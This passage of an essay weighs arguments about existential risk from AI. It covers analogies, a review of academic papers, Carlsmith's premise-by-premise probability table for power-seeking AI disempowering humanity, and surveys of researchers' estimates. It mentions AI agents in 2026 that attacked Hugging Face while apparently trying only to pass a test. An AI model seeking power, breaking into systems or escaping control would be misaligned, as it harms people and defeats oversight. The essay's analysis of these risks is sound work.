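The most useful reply was that it makes little sense to ask whether AI is more like an alien or a dog overall. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and the comparison works because it makes a particular point, even though the two are very different. Hesse would presumably have agreed, and we can apply her standard to Barnett's two animals. A golden retriever is safe mainly because breeders have selected friendly dogs for many generations, and also because it couldn't do much harm. A pet chimpanzee is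 dangerous because nobody has bred chimpanzees to live with people, and because an adult is very strong. Training an AI is more like breeding than like taking a wild animal home, as Barnett pointed out, but a superintelligence would be far more powerful than either animal, so we can't predict its behaviour from either of them.

### Unstated assumptions in academic papers

Academic journals have similar problems. In *AI going rogue?* (2026), Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI to find out what the arguments took for granted. They searched two large databases in September 2024, and at least two of them read each paper.

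Many of the papers define AI as a rival to humans and measure its progress by victories in games or scores on benchmarks. Many link the loss of human control to AI becoming conscious or self-aware, usually without explaining how that would happen. The five premises don't require AI to be either. Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, data centres, investment and politics that AI depends on.

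The papers also contain many probabilities and dates. One argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, while another suggests that AI agents built on language models could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues think such numbers give speculation an "aura of perceived objectivity" and make their authors look like experts on the future. They offer readers a checklist of questions, such as whether an author has moved from AI to AGI without saying so and whether the author gains from the attention.

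They conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise. That goes further than their evidence. The review shows that many authors argued badly, but a badly argued conclusion can still be true. As they acknowledge, their search missed work published elsewhere, and much of the debate takes place in books, reports and online essays. Their strongest complaint is about material conditions, which the usual comparisons leave out. Early humans and Spanish soldiers could find their own food, whereas AIs still need people to keep the power on.

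### From a comparison to a calculation

Barnett's criticism and the review both suggest setting out the steps of the argument so that readers can examine each one. Carlsmith did this in his 2021 report with six premises about the period up to 2070. They concern AIs that make plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. He gave each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, which makes it valid to multiply the probabilities.

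| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such AIs. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use. | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some that people use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
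| 5. This grows until practically all of humanity is permanently disempowered. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The result was about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

Doubling any one of these probabilities doubles the result. A reader who thinks safe AI is very hard to build, and gives premise 3 a probability of 80%, gets about 10%, while a reader who gives that premise 10% gets 1.3%. Making premise 6 certain raises the result only from 5.1% to 5.4%. Premises 3 and 5 have the most room to rise, and if both were certain, the result would be 32%.

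Readers can also update the calculation as the world changes. By late 2026, AI had outperformed experts in parts of science and engineering, and companies were competing to sell agents. A reader who now considered the first two premises certain, and kept the other probabilities the same, would get 9.9%. Readers can also use the table to match evidence to premises. The Spanish conquests bear on premise 5 because they show how a group can go from doing damage to taking control, and experiments on training bear on premise 3.

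Carlsmith warns against taking his figures too seriously. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. Dividing an argument into steps can also make the result too low. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% can't reach more than 53% with six premises, or 35% with ten, however strong the evidence. And the catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, for instance if people had no strong incentive to build such AIs but built them out of curiosity.

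He has doubts in the other direction as well. His argument describes one quite specific future, and he thinks such visions are generally wrong. He also notes that most of the people he discusses it with are friends and colleagues who already worry about the subject.

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo ranked his four premises by confidence, without giving numbers. He was most confident that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, and next most confident that such AIs, if misaligned, would gain control of humanity's future. He was less confident that their goals would be misaligned, and least confident that they would be agents with large-scale goals. He worried that his arguments about goals relied too much on imagining AIs as people, but he saw no easy way to avoid this, because humans succeeded through their drive to survive and thrive as well as their intelligence,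 and predicting what an AI will do requires considering what would motivate it.

So Carlsmith and Ngo disagree about which step is weakest. Carlsmith gave only a 40% probability to the step from serious damage to complete disempowerment, while Ngo considered gaining control one of the most reliable steps. Their premises aren't identical, and Carlsmith's don't require large-scale goals at the start. Ngo's doubt about goals has held up so far. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 made elaborate plans in the real world, but apparently their only goal was to pass a test.

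### Estimates and their critics

Most public estimates do not include such steps. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20%. Constantin reports that Jensen Huang called this figure "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that nobody would get on a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing.

Huang is right that nobody measured this number. There are no past AI takeovers to count, so the figure expresses how strongly Hinton believes something. But an estimate of zero would be no more scientific. Huang's objection is a good reason to ask how an estimate was reached, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

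Hinton's bus is also an analogy, and refusing to board it differs critically from refusing advanced AI. A passenger can wait for the next bus and lose an hour, while giving up advanced AI might mean giving up new medicines, and one country's refusal would not stop the others. The analogy shows that a 10% risk is high when lives are at stake, but it doesn't show what anyone should do about that risk.

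Several current and former researchers at AI companies gave high estimates of extinction risk in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that there was a greater than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" within ten years, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). According to the mathematician Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk at about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

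Paul Christiano has also become more worried. In September he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. By November, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, he thought that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months, and he called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. He was saying that a takeover could happen that soon at the current pace, not that it probably would.

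These statements are hard to compare because they concern different events, deadlines and conditions. Someone could consistently assign a 10% chance to extinction within ten years and a 50% chance to disempowerment within a century. It is also hard to tell how typical these researchers are, since people who think the risk is tiny have less reason to announce it.

Surveys partly solve that problem. A 2023 survey asked 2,778 AI researchers several questions about extinction, including how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results for that question. The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher figures.

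Estimates depend a great deal on who is asked. The organisers of a public event on the subject at Harvard asked their audience a similar question before it started, and the mean answer was 50.5%. In February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who expect a catastrophe are more likely to attend such events and to choose such careers. Those who work on the problem may also know more about it, so their higher estimates could reflect knowledge, selection or both.

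Critics also attack the 2023 survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects it with effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources and increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The critics say that focusing on this threat draws attention away from present problems such as discrimination and the loss of privacy. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that everyone who finished the survey had answered two of four differently worded questions about outcomes like extinction. The median answer was 5% on three of the questions and 10% on the other.

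So the result doesn't depend on one badly worded question. But consistent answers can still be wrong, and the researchers' answers on another subject were inconsistent. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked about fully automating every occupation, they didn't expect the chance to reach 50% until 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second milestone should come 69 years after the first. If the wording can change researchers' forecasts this much, their 5% is a rough guide at best.

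A team at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the answers suggest that most are not preoccupied with existential threats. This conflicts with the other survey less than it seems to, because a researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about something far more likely, such as misinformation.

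The 2023 figures are also old, and researchers asked today might well give different answers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that in a single year AI made great advances in working independently, hacking and speeding up AI research.

### Preparing for an uncertain arrival

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey published in November 2026 favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That doesn't tell us how likely they thought a catastrophe was, since even a small chance of a very large loss could be enough reason to want this.

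Ngo thinks people often disagree about how seriously to take the second species argument even when they mostly agree on how likely it is to be correct. He borrows an illustration from Stuart Russell. Suppose a message from space says aliens will land on Earth sometime in the next century. The message might be a hoax, and the aliens might be friendly, but it would still make sense to put a lot of effort into preparing because the landing would be such a huge event.

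The alien comparison works much better as an argument for preparing than as a prediction. Preparing makes sense if there is a reasonable chance that aliens will come, the stakes are very high and there is some way to prepare, even if nobody knows how aliens behave. All three conditions plausibly apply to AI.

The chance still matters, though. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if nobody prepares, r the fraction of that chance that preparation would remove, L the loss in a catastrophe and C the cost of preparing. Preparation is worthwhile, on average, if

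p × r × L > C.

Suppose the catastrophe would kill eight billion people and preparing would reduce its probability, p, by a tenth. If p is 5%, preparing saves 40 million lives on average. If p is one in a million, it saves 800, which would still justify some spending but not a reorganisation of the world economy.

Ngo warns that it is misleading to argue that the stakes make AI safety a major priority even if the chance of catastrophe is far below 1%, because most safety researchers believe the chance is much higher. If it really were that low, he adds, there would probably be basic confusions in the argument that people would have to clear up before they could do anything useful about safety. Arguing from tiny probabilities is also impractical, because nobody can tell a one-in-a-million risk of this kind from a one-in-a-billion risk, and the two would justify very different amounts of effort.

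Omaar's *Preparing for an AI Apocalypse* uses aliens to argue for the opposite conclusion. In 2023, many AI experts signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Omaar replied that by the same reasoning, preventing an alien invasion should be a global priority. Many astronomers think intelligent life may exist elsewhere, and Stephen Hawking warned that advanced aliens might come as conquerors, yet nobody proposes to stop exploring space or to build planetary defences. She concludes that policymakers shouldn't slow AI down because of equally speculative claims, and that such fears distract them from using AI to improve health care, education and transport.

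Omaar is right that a disaster doesn't become a priority just because it is possible. But in her version of the comparison, no message has arrived, there is no sign that aliens are on their way, and space exploration doesn't bring them measurably closer. AI companies say they are trying to build superintelligence, and anyone can follow their progress. Omaar also complained that the people who signed the statement had not explained how a catastrophe would happen. That was a fair criticism of a one-sentence statement, but not of Carlsmith's report, which had appeared two years earlier.

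Her point about distraction applies more strongly to some preparations than to others. Keeping AI agents from sharing systems during tests, or watching them for break-ins, takes fairly little effort and would have been useful in 2026 even if AI never threatens humanity as a whole. Halting the development of advanced AI would have a much larger downside, because it would also delay the benefits Omaar describes. Justifying a halt would require a much higher estimate of the risk, or good evidence that less drastic measures would fail.
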